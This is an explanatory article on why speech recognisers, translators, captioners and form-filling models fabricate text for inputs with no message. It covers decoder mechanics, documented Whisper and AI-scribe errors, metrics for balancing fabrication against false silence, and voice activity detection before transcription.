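# How speech, translation, captioning and structured-output models can be made to decline

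## Why some models always produce an output

Speech recognisers, machine translators, image captioners and form-filling models all turn an input into text of a fixed kind. Most of them do this for every input, even when there is nothing to report. For example, a speech recogniser may be given room tone, the faint noise of a room in which nobody is speaking. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) ran 42 clips of room tone through whisper-large-v3, a version of OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, and the model produced words for 26 of them. A typical invention over speechless audio is "thank you for watching". The correct transcript of such a clip is empty, so any text is an error (*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, 2026).

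A fabrication is output that nothing in the input supports. A model abstains when it returns no content, or an explicit marker that there was none to return. Abstaining is hard for these models because of the way they generate text.

### How a decoder writes, and how it stops

The component that writes the text, the decoder, works autoregressively. It produces one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the input and on the tokens already written. At every step the decoder computes a score, called a logit, for each item in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

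p(i) = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

In greedy decoding, the simplest rule, the program appends the item with the highest logit to the text and runs the decoder again. No separate step checks whether there is anything to write.

It ends when the decoder picks a reserved vocabulary item, such as end-of-transcript in a recogniser or end-of-sentence in a translator, or when the text reaches a length limit. A reserved item that ends or empties the output is a null token. For the output to be empty, the null token has to beat every word in the vocabulary at the very first position. The abstain margin measures how close it comes:

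m = ℓ(null token) − ℓ(best content token)

Greedy decoding returns nothing only if m is above zero.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a silent clip gives first-position logits of 4.0 for "Thank", 3.0 for "So" and 2.5 for the null token, with everything else negligible. The probabilities are about 63%, 23% and 14%, the null token's margin over "Thank" is −1.5, and the decoder writes "Thank". Stopping then becomes less likely for a while, because "you" nearly always follows "Thank" and hardly any sentence ends at "Thank you for", so the decoder can go on to write a whole sentence.

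Whisper has a second way to decline, which is to predict a special no-speech token. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced Whisper, describes training the decoder to name the language of each segment before transcribing it, or to predict the no-speech token instead of a language if nobody speaks. Zolkepli's remark that silence "is not a token it can emit" is therefore too strong as a description of the training. It is closer to the truth in practice, because software usually treats the token's probability as a separate score to compare with a threshold, and vLLM, a program that many companies use to run models, offers no such threshold.

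### What the decoder writes when the evidence is weak

Clear speech pushes the logit of one word far above the rest. When the audio carries little information, the ranking comes from the language prior, which is what the decoder learnt about which words tend to open a transcript and which tend to follow one another. Radford and colleagues call their decoder an "audio-conditional language model", and without informative audio it still predicts text as a language model does.

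Feeding a model silence exposes the prior fairly directly. *TAD* (2026) uses this trick on large audio-language models, which are chat models that accept sound as well as text. At each step the method computes one set of logits from the real clip and another from an all-zero waveform of the same length, then pushes the first away from the second:

ℓ′ = (1 + α) ℓ(real audio) − α ℓ(silence)

Here α sets the strength of the adjustment, which lowers the scores of words that score well even over silence and raises those of words that the audio supports. Subtracting the prior helps when there is some evidence to amplify, but its use for abstention is limited because it has no effect when the real clip is digital silence. The two sets of logits are then identical, and the expression reduces to ℓ(real audio), which is the unmodified model.

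*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) reports how several speech recognisers handled recordings with 30% of the audio masked. Whisper-small inserted 51,797 words that the speakers had not said, and 86% of those insertions were loops in which the decoder repeated a phrase, sometimes hundreds of times. The larger whisper-large-v3 inserted 10,365, of which 35% were loops. Wav2Vec2, a recogniser with no language model, also inserted material, but it was mostly phonetic garble, with under 2% repetition. This is not a controlled test, because the models differ in more than their decoders, but the results are consistent with the view that the audio side loses the signal and the decoder supplies the text.

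*The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) makes a related distinction between grounding failure and semantic hallucination. In a grounding failure, the audio no longer adequately constrains the output, which may then be nonsense, a loop or a readable sentence. Only the readable sentence is a semantic hallucination, so fluent fabrication requires a loss of grounding but doesn't always follow from it. The fluent cases matter most to a reader, who can easily spot a loop but can't tell that a plausible sentence is wrong without the recording.

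Replacing the decoder with a modern chat model does not remove the problem. *HalluAudio* (2026), a benchmark for audio-language models, includes examples in which many models wrote specific, well-formed transcripts of clips with no intelligible speech, though some models abstained.

### Where "I don't know" is itself a wrong answer

A chat model doesn't need a null token to decline a question it can't answer, because it can reply "I don't know." Four common forms of output don't allow such a reply.

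In a transcript, "I don't know" means that somebody in the recording said it. A reader of a translation will likewise attribute the sentence to the author of the source text. A caption describes an image, often for a person who cannot see it, and that person will take an apology in its place as the description. A form with required fields may not allow the sentence at all. If a field accepts only "positive", "negative" or "mixed", software that reads the form will reject anything else. Usman (2026) found in *PhantomFill* that in 98% of free-text trials GPT-5.5 declined to characterise replies it had not seen, but that it invented a verdict in all 40 trials where a form required one.

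The remedy in all four cases is a signal that readers and software will not mistake for content. It can be an empty string, an agreed marker such as "inaudible", or an escape value, which is a valid entry in the output format that marks the information as absent.

### Why training data holds so few empty answers

A decoder could learn to choose the null token first if its training data often paired silent inputs with empty targets, but such pairs are rare.

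Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet, cut into 30-second segments. They included segments without speech, for which the target transcript is empty, but sampled them less often than the others. Builders of other speech corpora commonly keep only the stretches with speech, so models trained on those corpora get no silent segments.

Zolkepli tried to measure how many failures this cutting hides by running whisper-large-v3 on 8,000 clips from each of several collections. A clip counted as a failure if the model repeated a token six or more times in a row, or wrote words where a voice activity detector (VAD), a separate model that marks which stretches contain speech, found no speech. The model failed on 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, which consists of podcasts and YouTube videos cut to speech, and on 54.70% of clips from AudioSet,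 which also comes from YouTube but isn't cut this way. Some of that gap probably reflects AudioSet's heavy background noise, but the failure rate is more than a hundred times higher, so the cutting could still have a large effect.

Smaller or more specialised speech recognisers trained on Whisper's transcripts also lack examples of when to output nothing. Their developers sensibly filter out transcripts that look fabricated, but the filter discards the audio clip too, so the new model is never trained to return the correct, empty transcript for that clip.

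Some training examples do more harm than leaving them out would. Subtitlers sometimes put a sign-off or a credit over closing music. If a 30-second segment contains only the music, its target is a sentence that nobody spoke, and training rewards the model for writing it. The evidence that this happened to Whisper is circumstantial, but the phrases it invents look very much like subtitles. Zolkepli lists recurring phrases that were not in the audio, including "thank you for watching", its Malay equivalent and a Russian "to be continued".

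Radford and colleagues report that early Whisper models guessed speakers' names, almost always wrongly, because many of the training transcripts included names that the audio rarely revealed. Brief further training on transcripts without such names stopped this.

### The 2024 study of harm, and cases since

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), the study that made the problem widely known, used recorded interviews rather than silent files. The interviews came from the research archive AphasiaBank and included people with aphasia, a language disorder that usually follows a stroke or other brain injury, and a control group without it. The researchers cut the recordings into 13,140 segments of roughly one sentence each and ran them through OpenAI's Whisper service in April 2023 and again in May. Invented text tended to change between runs, so they looked for segments where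 the two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the true one, then checked those by hand.

The researchers confirmed invented phrases or sentences in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Most of these transcripts began accurately, then continued with invented text. One speaker said "Cinderella danced with the prince and...", and Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something the researchers classed as harmful: violence or sexual innuendo, false names, relationships or health conditions, or text imitating a broadcaster or website. The method misses any invention that was the same in both transcripts of a segment, so the true rate was probably higher.

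Segments from speakers with aphasia produced inventions more often than those from the control group (1.7% against 1.2%). Speakers with aphasia also paused far more, with no detectable voice in 41% of their audio, against 15% for the control group. A regression linked a larger silent share to more inventions, but the effect was moderate. The estimated odds of an invention were a little under 30% higher at the aphasia group's average silent share than at the control group's, so pauses leave much unexplained.

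The result is out of date as a measurement of Whisper. When Koenecke and colleagues re-ran the 187 segments in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 still failed. They found no comparable invented text when they ran the same segments through systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. I would be wary of relying on that comparison alone, because the segments were exactly those on which Whisper had failed, and a rival could do well on them and still fail elsewhere.

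Since then, most of the documented errors have come from medicine, where AI scribes record a consultation and draft the clinical note. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes a procurement test in which 20 approved vendors processed the same two simulated consultations. Nine systems fabricated information, including "no masses found" when nobody had discussed masses. Twelve recorded a different drug than the doctor prescribed, and 17 missed details of the patient's mental health in at least one test. Two recordings is a small sample, and the vendors worked offline, so they could have run the audio repeatedly and picked the best result.

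*One note in three* (2026) is a larger study, covering 565 notes that three scribes in actual use wrote for 142 consultations. Its reviewers verified 618 findings. Grouping them one way gives about 265 distinct errors, and grouping them another way gives between 352 and 529.

In England, patients have often been the ones to notice AI scribe errors. The patient watchdog Healthwatch began its research after people reported errors in their records (*What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?*, 2026). *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts some of the cases. One note told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned. Another patient was wrongly informed of nerve damage because a scribe had dropped "null" from "null demyelination". A social worker quoted by Social Work Today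 described a summary that indicated suicidal thoughts the client had never mentioned.

An AI scribe usually combines a speech recogniser with a language model that summarises the transcript, and either can invent content. "No masses found" seems more likely to have come from the language model filling in an entry expected in the note than from the recogniser inventing speech during a silence.

*U.S. v. Smith*, a criminal case in Michigan, involved a different sort of error. The government produced an AI transcript of an interview in which the defendant appeared to say "But I need to have an attorney here." Judge Terrence Berg listened to the recording and heard a question, "Do I need to have an attorney here?" The difference matters, as Patrice (2026) explains in *AI Error Nearly Gave Defendant His Constitutional Right To Counsel*, because a suspect's request for a lawyer has legal force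 only if it is unambiguous.

### Three reasons to abstain

The models should abstain for different reasons in these cases, so a mechanism that works for one may be useless for another. A silence detector, for example, would not have helped Judge Berg.

Some inputs contain no message, such as room tone, a blank page or a support ticket with no customer message, and the right output for them is empty. Most of the mechanisms in the later sections address this case: a VAD before the recogniser, filters for known phrases after it, null tokens, training on empty targets, edits to the network, and escape values in forms. The aphasia recordings are harder to handle because the message stops but the audio continues, so a check on the whole file would find speech and let it through.

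Sometimes the input contains a message that the model cannot recover, such as speech under traffic noise or text in a language the translator handles poorly. An empty transcript would be misleading here because it implies that nobody spoke, whereas "inaudible" would be accurate. A voice activity detector (VAD) does not help, because it correctly reports speech. A score on the output can help, such as the recogniser's confidence, a quality estimate for a translation (made without a reference translation), or a measure of how well a caption fits its image. In a form, an escape value such as "insufficient_evidence" also covers this case.

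The *Smith* transcript is an example of an output that is probably wrong. The model recovered nearly all of the sentence but got the important part wrong. The system can again use confidence or quality scores, and withhold outputs that score below a threshold or send them to a person. The scores work less well on this kind of error because a fluent mistake can score highly, and because withholding an output also withholds some correct words.

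People sometimes say "thank you for watching", and a filter that deletes the phrase whenever it appears will delete it even when a speaker really said it, so the harm isn't limited to scores.

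## Measuring fabrication and false silence together

A model that never outputs anything is useless, but it scores perfectly on a test set that contains only inputs with no message, such as silence, blank pages and empty documents. This kind of test set favours any system that behaves like that model.

Zolkepli compared five versions of Whisper, two of which the developer Mesolitica had tuned for Malay. One of the Malay versions wrote words for only 9.3% of 1,168 clips of non-speech sound, against 89.9% for whisper-large-v3. But the same Malay version returned nothing for 58.0% of clips of repeated speech. Across the five versions, those that wrote less over non-speech also tended to recover fewer spoken phrases (correlation 0.63), though five versions are too few to give this result much weight.

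An evaluation therefore needs both message-free inputs and valid ones, and the system should process them in the same run, with the same weights, settings and thresholds. Otherwise a developer could measure silence with a strict threshold and accuracy with a lenient one, then publish two scores that no single system achieves together.

Retraining is another reason to measure both, because it can damage a model's ability to answer, and someone who checks only its decisions could miss the damage. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained language models to decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. Models trained on the correct decision alone kept on average only 33.7% of their original performance in mathematics and 19.9% in science, while reinforcement learning on the same decision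 preserved about 100%.

*Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) describes a release test that checks for both fabrication and false silence. A new version has to stay below seven limits on word error rate (WER), which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. It also has to identify the language correctly at least 95% of the time and write nothing on a fixed set of silent and noisy clips. A model that never writes anything would pass the last check but fail the WER limits, because its WER on any speech is 100%.

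### Four rates

Fabrication rate and false silence each describe one kind of input:

fabrication rate = message-free inputs that get content ÷ all message-free inputs

false silence = inputs with a message that get no content ÷ all inputs with a message

Coverage and selective risk come from research on selective prediction, the study of models that may decline to answer:

coverage = inputs that get an output ÷ all inputs

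selective risk = total error of the outputs given ÷ number of outputs given

The mute model has a fabrication rate of 0%, a false silence rate of 100% and coverage of 0%. Its selective risk is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

Coverage is harder to interpret when the test set includes message-free inputs. If their share is q, then:

coverage = q × fabrication rate + (1 − q) × (1 − false silence)

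If half the clips are silent, a perfect recogniser has 50% coverage, but so does a system that outputs text for every silent clip and none for the clips with speech. High coverage is clearly good only when every input should get an output, as in most of the selective prediction literature.

The error in selective risk is often 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines selective risk for any measure of loss, so a developer could instead use the WER of each transcript.

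Keeping selective risk low can mean withholding most correct answers. Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues (2024), in *Selective "Selective Prediction"*, set a 10% limit on the error rate of BLIP2, a model that answers questions about images. BLIP2 then answered about 4% of the questions and withheld 94% of the answers it had right.

### Ranking outputs by confidence

Lowering the confidence threshold lets through more outputs and usually more errors. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk at each level of coverage.

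Suppose a system produces ten outputs, ranked from most to least confident, and those at ranks 4, 7, 9 and 10 are wrong. Each column below gives the result of keeping every output up to that column's rank.

| Lowest rank kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output at that rank | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
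| Coverage | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Selective risk | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 20% | 17% | 29% | 25% | 33% | 40% |

The risk is 0% at 30% coverage, 20% at 50%, 25% at 80% and 40% at 100%. It doesn't always rise with coverage. Keeping six outputs is less risky here than keeping four, because the extra two are both right.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) condenses the curve into one number, and lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the usual formula for a finite test set, the average of the risks at each rank:

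AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) ÷ N

Here Rᵢ is the selective risk among the i most confident outputs. The example gives about 0.189. A perfect ranking of the same outputs would put the four errors last and give 0.113. Even a perfect ranking can't reach zero, because the outputs kept at high coverage include errors.

Papers calculate AURC differently, so their values may not be comparable. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and divides the area by the width of the range covered. That would give 0.187 for the ten outputs, or 0.169 without the division. The paper also cautions that pooling the results of several trained models can give a noticeably different AURC from averaging their separate values.

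### What the area hides

AURC depends on both how often the model is wrong and how well its confidence separates right outputs from wrong ones. If outputs are ranked at random, the expected AURC equals the model's overall error rate. A model that is wrong one time in ten and assigns confidence at random would average about 0.10, beating the example's 0.189, even though its scores are useless for deciding when to abstain.

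One remedy is to rescale. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) reports relative AURC, which is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one:

relative AURC = (AURC − perfect AURC) ÷ (random AURC − perfect AURC)

For the ten outputs this is (0.189 − 0.113) ÷ (0.400 − 0.113), or about 0.26. Another remedy is to report ranking quality separately. *Operadic consistency* (2026) gives the area under the accuracy-coverage curve together with AUROC, which does not depend on accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. In the example, 20 of the 24 possible pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.83.

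*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) objects to AURC, and the objection also applies to rescaled versions. An error at rank 1 raises the risk at every level of coverage, and raises it most at low coverage, where it is averaged with few other outputs. AURC can therefore improve when a system becomes both less accurate and worse at ranking.

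Ten outputs are enough to show this. Suppose system A is wrong at ranks 1 and 10, and system B at ranks 4, 5 and 6. B makes more errors (three against two) and ranks them worse (an AUROC of 0.43 against 0.50). Yet B has the lower AURC (0.259 against 0.303), which is supposed to mean that it is better.

Traub and colleagues propose dividing the errors that get through by all inputs, including those on which the system abstains. The area under the resulting curve is the AUGRC (area under the generalised risk-coverage curve). For right-or-wrong outputs, with accuracy written as a:

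AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

This gives 0.10 for A and 0.165 for B, which is the order we want. It always improves when accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays the same. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets. In one case, AURC favoured the less accurate and worse-ranked of two methods because of a few confident errors on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Transcripts have labelling errors too, so I expect the same problem in speech.

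Neither area was designed for a test set that mixes valid inputs with ones the system should reject outright. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) extends AURC to this case by using two scores, each with its own threshold. This would suit a recogniser that has both a speech detector and a confidence score. The result is optimistic because it assumes the best combination of thresholds at every level of coverage.

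*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores models on 15,000 questions, half of which they should refuse. A correct answer or a proper refusal earns 1 point, a needless refusal loses 2 in the main setting, and a wrong answer loses an amount that depends on its likely consequences. A model that refused every question would average −0.5 points there. The summary measure, UtilityAUC, is the area under the curve of average points as coverage rises, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

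The penalties matter in practice. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, against 61% for GPT-5, but properly refused only 62% of the unanswerable ones, against 80%. It scored slightly lower on UtilityAUC (0.730 against 0.735). The penalties are also the weak point, because language models judged the consequences, and their ranking agreed only fairly well with that of 25 human annotators (a correlation of 0.71). The order of the 20 models tested was mostly stable when the penalty for a needless refusal was between 0.5 and 4 points, but changed more from 8 points.

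### Pricing the two errors in speech

For speech recognisers there is a simpler price. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *The Null Token Knows*, use a weighted cost:

C = F + kD

F is the number of fabricated words per minute of non-speech audio, D is the number of words deleted from the reference transcript per minute of speech, and k is the harm of a deletion relative to a fabrication. Lower is better. Three invented systems show how it works:

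| System | F | D | Cost at k = 1 | Cost at k = 2.5 | Cost at k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 30 | 2 | 32 | 35 | 40 |
| Strict | 5 | 12 | 17 | 35 | 65 |
| Mute | 0 | 150 | 150 | 375 | 750 |

The strict system fabricates 25 fewer words but deletes 10 more, so it is better only if k is below 2.5. The mute model is not the best choice at any of the three values because it deletes everything the speakers say.

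Strictly, k has to account for how much of each kind of audio the system receives as well as for harm, because F and D are measured per minute of different audio. If a deleted word does twice the harm of an invented one, and the system receives three minutes of speech for every minute without any, k should be 6. Borodin and colleagues report costs for k from 0.5 to 10 instead of choosing one value, and which of their systems is best changes within that range.

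F covers only audio without speech, so the cost would not include the "Thank you for watching!" that Whisper added to the Cinderella sentence. D includes words the recogniser dropped from otherwise good transcripts, as well as cases where it returned nothing. Neither F nor D includes misheard words.

### What counts as an output

Even the fabrication rate depends on what the scorer counts. On Zolkepli's 42 room-tone clips, the rate for whisper-large-v3 rises from 62% to 100% if a lone full stop counts as well as words. The Malay version scored 16.7% either way. A stray full stop may not matter to a person reading captions, but it does matter when a program treats any non-empty transcript as speech.

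*AURA* (Shankar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both a raw and a normalised rate. The raw rate counts any text that remains after removing spaces. The normalised rate first applies Whisper's text normaliser, which standardises spelling and removes punctuation, so it cannot be higher than the raw rate.

The choice of normaliser also affects the measured fabrication rate. Borodin and colleagues remove punctuation, digits and event tags such as "[music]", then count a clip as fabrication if any letters remain. This made no difference for 13 of 15 models, but it lowered the rate for OWSM, an open speech recogniser, by 6.67 percentage points. Most of the excluded outputs contained only tags, and excluding those is reasonable because "[music]" correctly describes music. Eight contained only numbers, which I would count because a number that nobody spoke could be a dose or a price.

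### Why word error rate is not enough

The formula for WER is:

WER = (S + D + I) ÷ N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the reference transcript. D is a count here, but a rate per minute in the weighted cost. N is zero for a silent clip, so WER can't be calculated for that clip alone.

WER also cannot separate invented words from misheard ones. Suppose a doctor says "take two tablets daily". The transcripts "take ten tablets daily" and "take two tablets daily thanks" both have a WER of 25%, but the recogniser may have misheard "two" in the first and invented "thanks" in the second. Counting only insertions doesn't help, because a misheard word can come out as two.

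In real recordings, word error rate (WER) often fails to distinguish fabrication from ordinary recognition errors. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) had annotators listen to 3,611 clips from company earnings calls and mark text from seven recognisers that had no phonetic match in the audio. WER overlapped heavily between transcripts with and without such text, and some with invented words had a WER as low as 6.25%. Most of the measures tested, including WER, detected fabrication with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.8, where 0.5 is chance. Comparing the lengths of the output and the reference did worse, at 0.62 or below. *HALAS* used clips on which the recognisers disagreed, so ordinary recognition errors are probably more common there than in everyday audio, and WER might do somewhat better elsewhere.

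A stricter text comparison doesn't solve the problem. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* flags outputs that share no run of four words with the reference, but most of the outputs it flagged were bad mishearings of short utterances, where one wrong word can eliminate every four-word match. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) includes a narrower check, which flags a phrase from a list of known inventions only if the phrase is missing from the reference. It doesn't flag "thank you for watching" when the speaker really says it, but it can't find inventions that aren't on the list. Listening to the audio is still the only good way to find inventions mixed in with real speech.

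A few long outputs can also distort an average error rate. *Robust Assamese Speech Recognition through Controlled Fine-Tuning of Whisper Models* (2026) defines a hallucination error rate that divides unsupported words by the length of the reference, and warns that long outputs can inflate it. If a model looped for 200 words after a one-word reply, it would score about 20,000%. WER has the same weakness. Zolkepli found that the quieter Malay version had a WER of 60.7% on real Malaysian speech, but 33.9% without the roughly 1% of clips in which it looped. Both figures are useful because the loops are real failures, but the overall average alone suggests that the model performs badly on all clips.

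### Small tests and narrow accuracy checks

With 42 clips, each clip changes the fabrication rate by 2.4 percentage points. Whisper-large-v3 failed on 26 of them, which gives a 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, of about 47% to 75%. A model that stayed silent on all 42 could still have a true fabrication rate of up to 8%. Borodin and colleagues used 630 non-speech clips, which lowers that upper limit to 0.6%.

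Bootstrap intervals, which the Greek-English project generally uses, are a poor choice when no clip fails. The method repeatedly resamples clips from the test set and recalculates the failure rate. With no failures, every rate is zero, so the interval has no width and implies more certainty than the data support. Both methods also treat clips as independent, which overstates the evidence from Zolkepli's silent set because its clips combine six noise levels with seven durations.

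The valid half of the test needs as much care, because an English test can miss a collapse in other languages. LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings, is often used to check that a change has not harmed accuracy. The other Malay version of Whisper matched whisper-large-v3 on it, with a WER of 3.5% for both. Zolkepli then tested 20 clips in each of 58 languages using character error rate, which applies the WER formula to characters and so works for languages without spaces between words. The median language had an error rate of 0.075 with whisper-large-v3 and 1.05 with the Malay version.

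Tests on clean English speech can also miss false silence on other English speech. Borodin and colleagues warn against choosing among retrained models by WER on clean speech, because one retrained version of whisper-large-v3 returned nothing for 62 of 100 clips of spontaneous speech. The valid inputs should therefore include the accents, languages and noise the system will encounter in use, with false silence reported for each group.

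## Detecting speech before transcription and filtering known phrases after it

Many transcription systems first run a voice activity detector (VAD) and pass only the stretches it marks as speech to the recogniser, which cannot invent words for audio it never receives. Some also search the transcript for phrases that the recogniser often invents, and delete them. Neither method changes the recogniser, so a developer can add both to a model already in use.

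### From audio frames to segments

A detector first divides the audio into short frames. Silero, a small open detector, uses 512-sample frames, which last 32 milliseconds at the usual rate of 16,000 samples per second. A neural network then estimates the probability that each frame contains speech. These networks are much smaller than transcription models. FireRedVAD, part of the transcription system described in *FireRedASR2S* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), has about 0.6 million parameters, compared with roughly 1.5 billion for whisper-large-v3.

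Ordinary program code turns the row of probabilities into segments. Praat's *speech activity detection with Silero VAD*, a manual page for a program that phoneticians use, gives the steps and their standard values:

1. A segment opens when the probability rises above the onset threshold, 0.5.
2. It stays open until the probability falls below a lower offset threshold, 0.35, and remains there for at least 0.1 seconds.
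3. The program discards any segment that is not longer than 0.25 seconds.
4. It merges segments that are less than 0.2 seconds apart.
5. It extends each segment by 0.03 seconds at both ends, which is called padding.

The recogniser then runs only on the audio left after speech detection. The threshold for ending a speech segment (offset) is lower than the one for starting it (onset) because the speech probability dips inside ordinary speech, for example while the lips close for a "p", and a single threshold would split words. SpeechBrain, a speech toolkit, sets the onset threshold at 0.5 and the offset threshold at 0.25. FireRedVAD also smooths the probabilities with a moving average before applying its threshold.

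The defaults vary a good deal, even between programs built on the same detector. The table compares Praat, faster-whisper (a faster version of Whisper whose settings appear in Tessl's *voice activity detection*) and LiveKit (a toolkit for building voice agents). All three use Silero with an onset threshold of 0.5.

| Program | Shortest segment kept | Silence that ends a segment | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|
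| Praat | 0.25 s | 0.1 s | 0.03 s |
| faster-whisper | no minimum | 2 s | 0.4 s |
| LiveKit | 0.05 s | 0.55 s | 0.5 s, before speech |

### A faint speaker in a quiet office

Suppose a developer sets up a gate in a quiet office. Everyone in the test recordings sits near the microphone and scores above 0.9, while typing reaches 0.65. The developer picks 0.7 for both thresholds, a minimum of 0.25 seconds and no padding. Then a colleague at the far end of the table says "Don't send it", from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds into the recording. In this invented example the detector gives the following probabilities for each tenth of a second:

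| Start (s) | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Only one value exceeds 0.7, so the segment lasts 0.1 seconds and the program discards it, leaving the colleague's speech out of the transcript. Padding alone would not help because the program checks the minimum length before it pads.

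With the offset threshold at 0.35, the segment runs from 0.3 to 0.8 seconds and is kept. But it omits the first 0.2 seconds of the sentence, and if "Don't" fell there, the recogniser receives only "send it". Adding 0.2 seconds of padding at each end extends the segment to 0.1–1.0 seconds, which covers the whole sentence.

Neither change would have helped if the onset threshold had been 0.8, because no segment would have opened. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 makes the gate more sensitive to faint speech, but the typing, which scored 0.65, would then open segments too.

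### Miss and false-alarm rates

A detector's miss rate is the share of speech frames that it marks as non-speech, and its false-alarm rate is the share of non-speech frames that it marks as speech. Xu and colleagues measured both on 9,443 recordings in 102 languages, in which people had marked the speech by hand. They used a threshold of 0.5 for every neural detector:

| Detector | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
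|---|---|---|
| FireRedVAD | 3.62% | 2.69% |
| Silero | 3.95% | 9.41% |
| TEN | 2.95% | 15.47% |
| FunASR | 0.42% | 44.03% |
| WebRTC | 64.15% | 2.83% |

FunASR misses almost no speech but passes nearly half of the non-speech, while WebRTC, an older detector, does roughly the opposite. FireRedVAD's own developers ran the comparison, and they used a single threshold, which may suit some detectors better than others. The recordings are of people reading sentences aloud, which is easier to detect than speech in a meeting.

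A low false-alarm rate can still let through a lot of noise if the recording is mostly silent. In an hour of audio with six minutes of speech, a gate with Silero's rates would pass about 5.8 minutes of speech and 5.1 minutes of non-speech. With FireRedVAD's rates, it would pass about 1.5 minutes of non-speech. *This is Houston. Say again, please* (2020) describes this problem in recordings from the Apollo 11 mission, where long silences separate very short messages. A detector tuned on the standard measure passed so much silence that the error in labelling speakers rose by up to half, and the developers had to retune the detector's thresholds.

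The published error rates for pyannote, an open toolkit for working out who speaks when, are harder to use because they are components of a speaker-labelling error. *Overlap-aware low-latency online speaker diarization based on end-to-end local segmentation* (2021) lists 10.9% missed speech and 4.3% false alarms for pyannote's model on AMI, a collection of recorded meetings, and 3.0% and 4.6% on VoxConverse, which comes from online videos. If two people talk at once and the system credits only one, the other's speech counts as missed, even though a gate would have let both through. The miss rates therefore probably overstate how much speech a pyannote gate would lose.

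*End-to-end speaker segmentation for overlap-aware resegmentation* (2021), the paper describing that model, reports detection thresholds chosen separately for each dataset to minimise the sum of the two error rates. A developer who reuses those thresholds also adopts the assumption that the two errors matter equally.

Detectors can do much worse on unfamiliar audio. In *System Description for the Displace Speaker Diarization Challenge 2023* (2024), Silero 4.0 missed 17.3% of speech in conversations that mixed Hindi and English, and its false alarm rate was 5.4%. The entrants blamed the lack of Hindi in its training data. Silero's developers now report training on more than 6,000 languages, so the gap may have narrowed, but a team working with an unusual language or microphone should still measure its own miss rate.

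A detector's miss rate also depends on the reference labels, because some count a short pause inside a sentence as speech and others count it as silence. *ClusterVAD* (2026) compares two sets of labels for AMI, and one marks as speech 90% of the pauses of 0.2 to 2 seconds that appear in the other. A detector that correctly finds those pauses gets a higher miss rate under the labels that mark them as speech, although it has lost no words.

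### WhisperX and the systems that followed

Whisper processes at most 30 seconds of audio at a time. For longer recordings, OpenAI's program moves a window along the audio and uses Whisper's predicted timestamps to set where the next window starts, so an error in one window can carry into the next.

In *WhisperX*, Bain, Huh and colleagues (2023) replaced this with a procedure they called cut and merge. They ran pyannote's detector over the whole recording, with an onset threshold of 0.767 and an offset threshold of 0.377. If a speech segment was longer than 30 seconds, the program cut it at the point between 15 and 30 seconds where the speech probability was lowest, which is usually a pause or a breath. It then merged neighbouring short segments into chunks of up to 30 seconds, because Whisper transcribes better with more context. Whisper could process these chunks in parallel, without using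 the text of earlier ones.

On TED talks, WhisperX lowered Whisper's WER from 10.5% to 9.7% and the rate of inserted words from 7.7% to 6.7%. On a set of YouTube videos, repeated five-word sequences fell from 131 to 75. These gains are modest, but talks contain little silence for the speech detector to remove. The larger benefit was speed, as WhisperX ran nearly twelve times as fast as Whisper alone. Running Whisper in parallel without the detector raised WER on the TED talks to 78.8%, because the cuts between segments fell in the middle of words.

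Merging segments can make fabrication harder to suppress, because a chunk that runs from the start of one segment to the end of another includes the silence between them. Two short remarks 20 seconds apart could fit in one chunk, and the recogniser would then receive the 20 seconds of silence as well.

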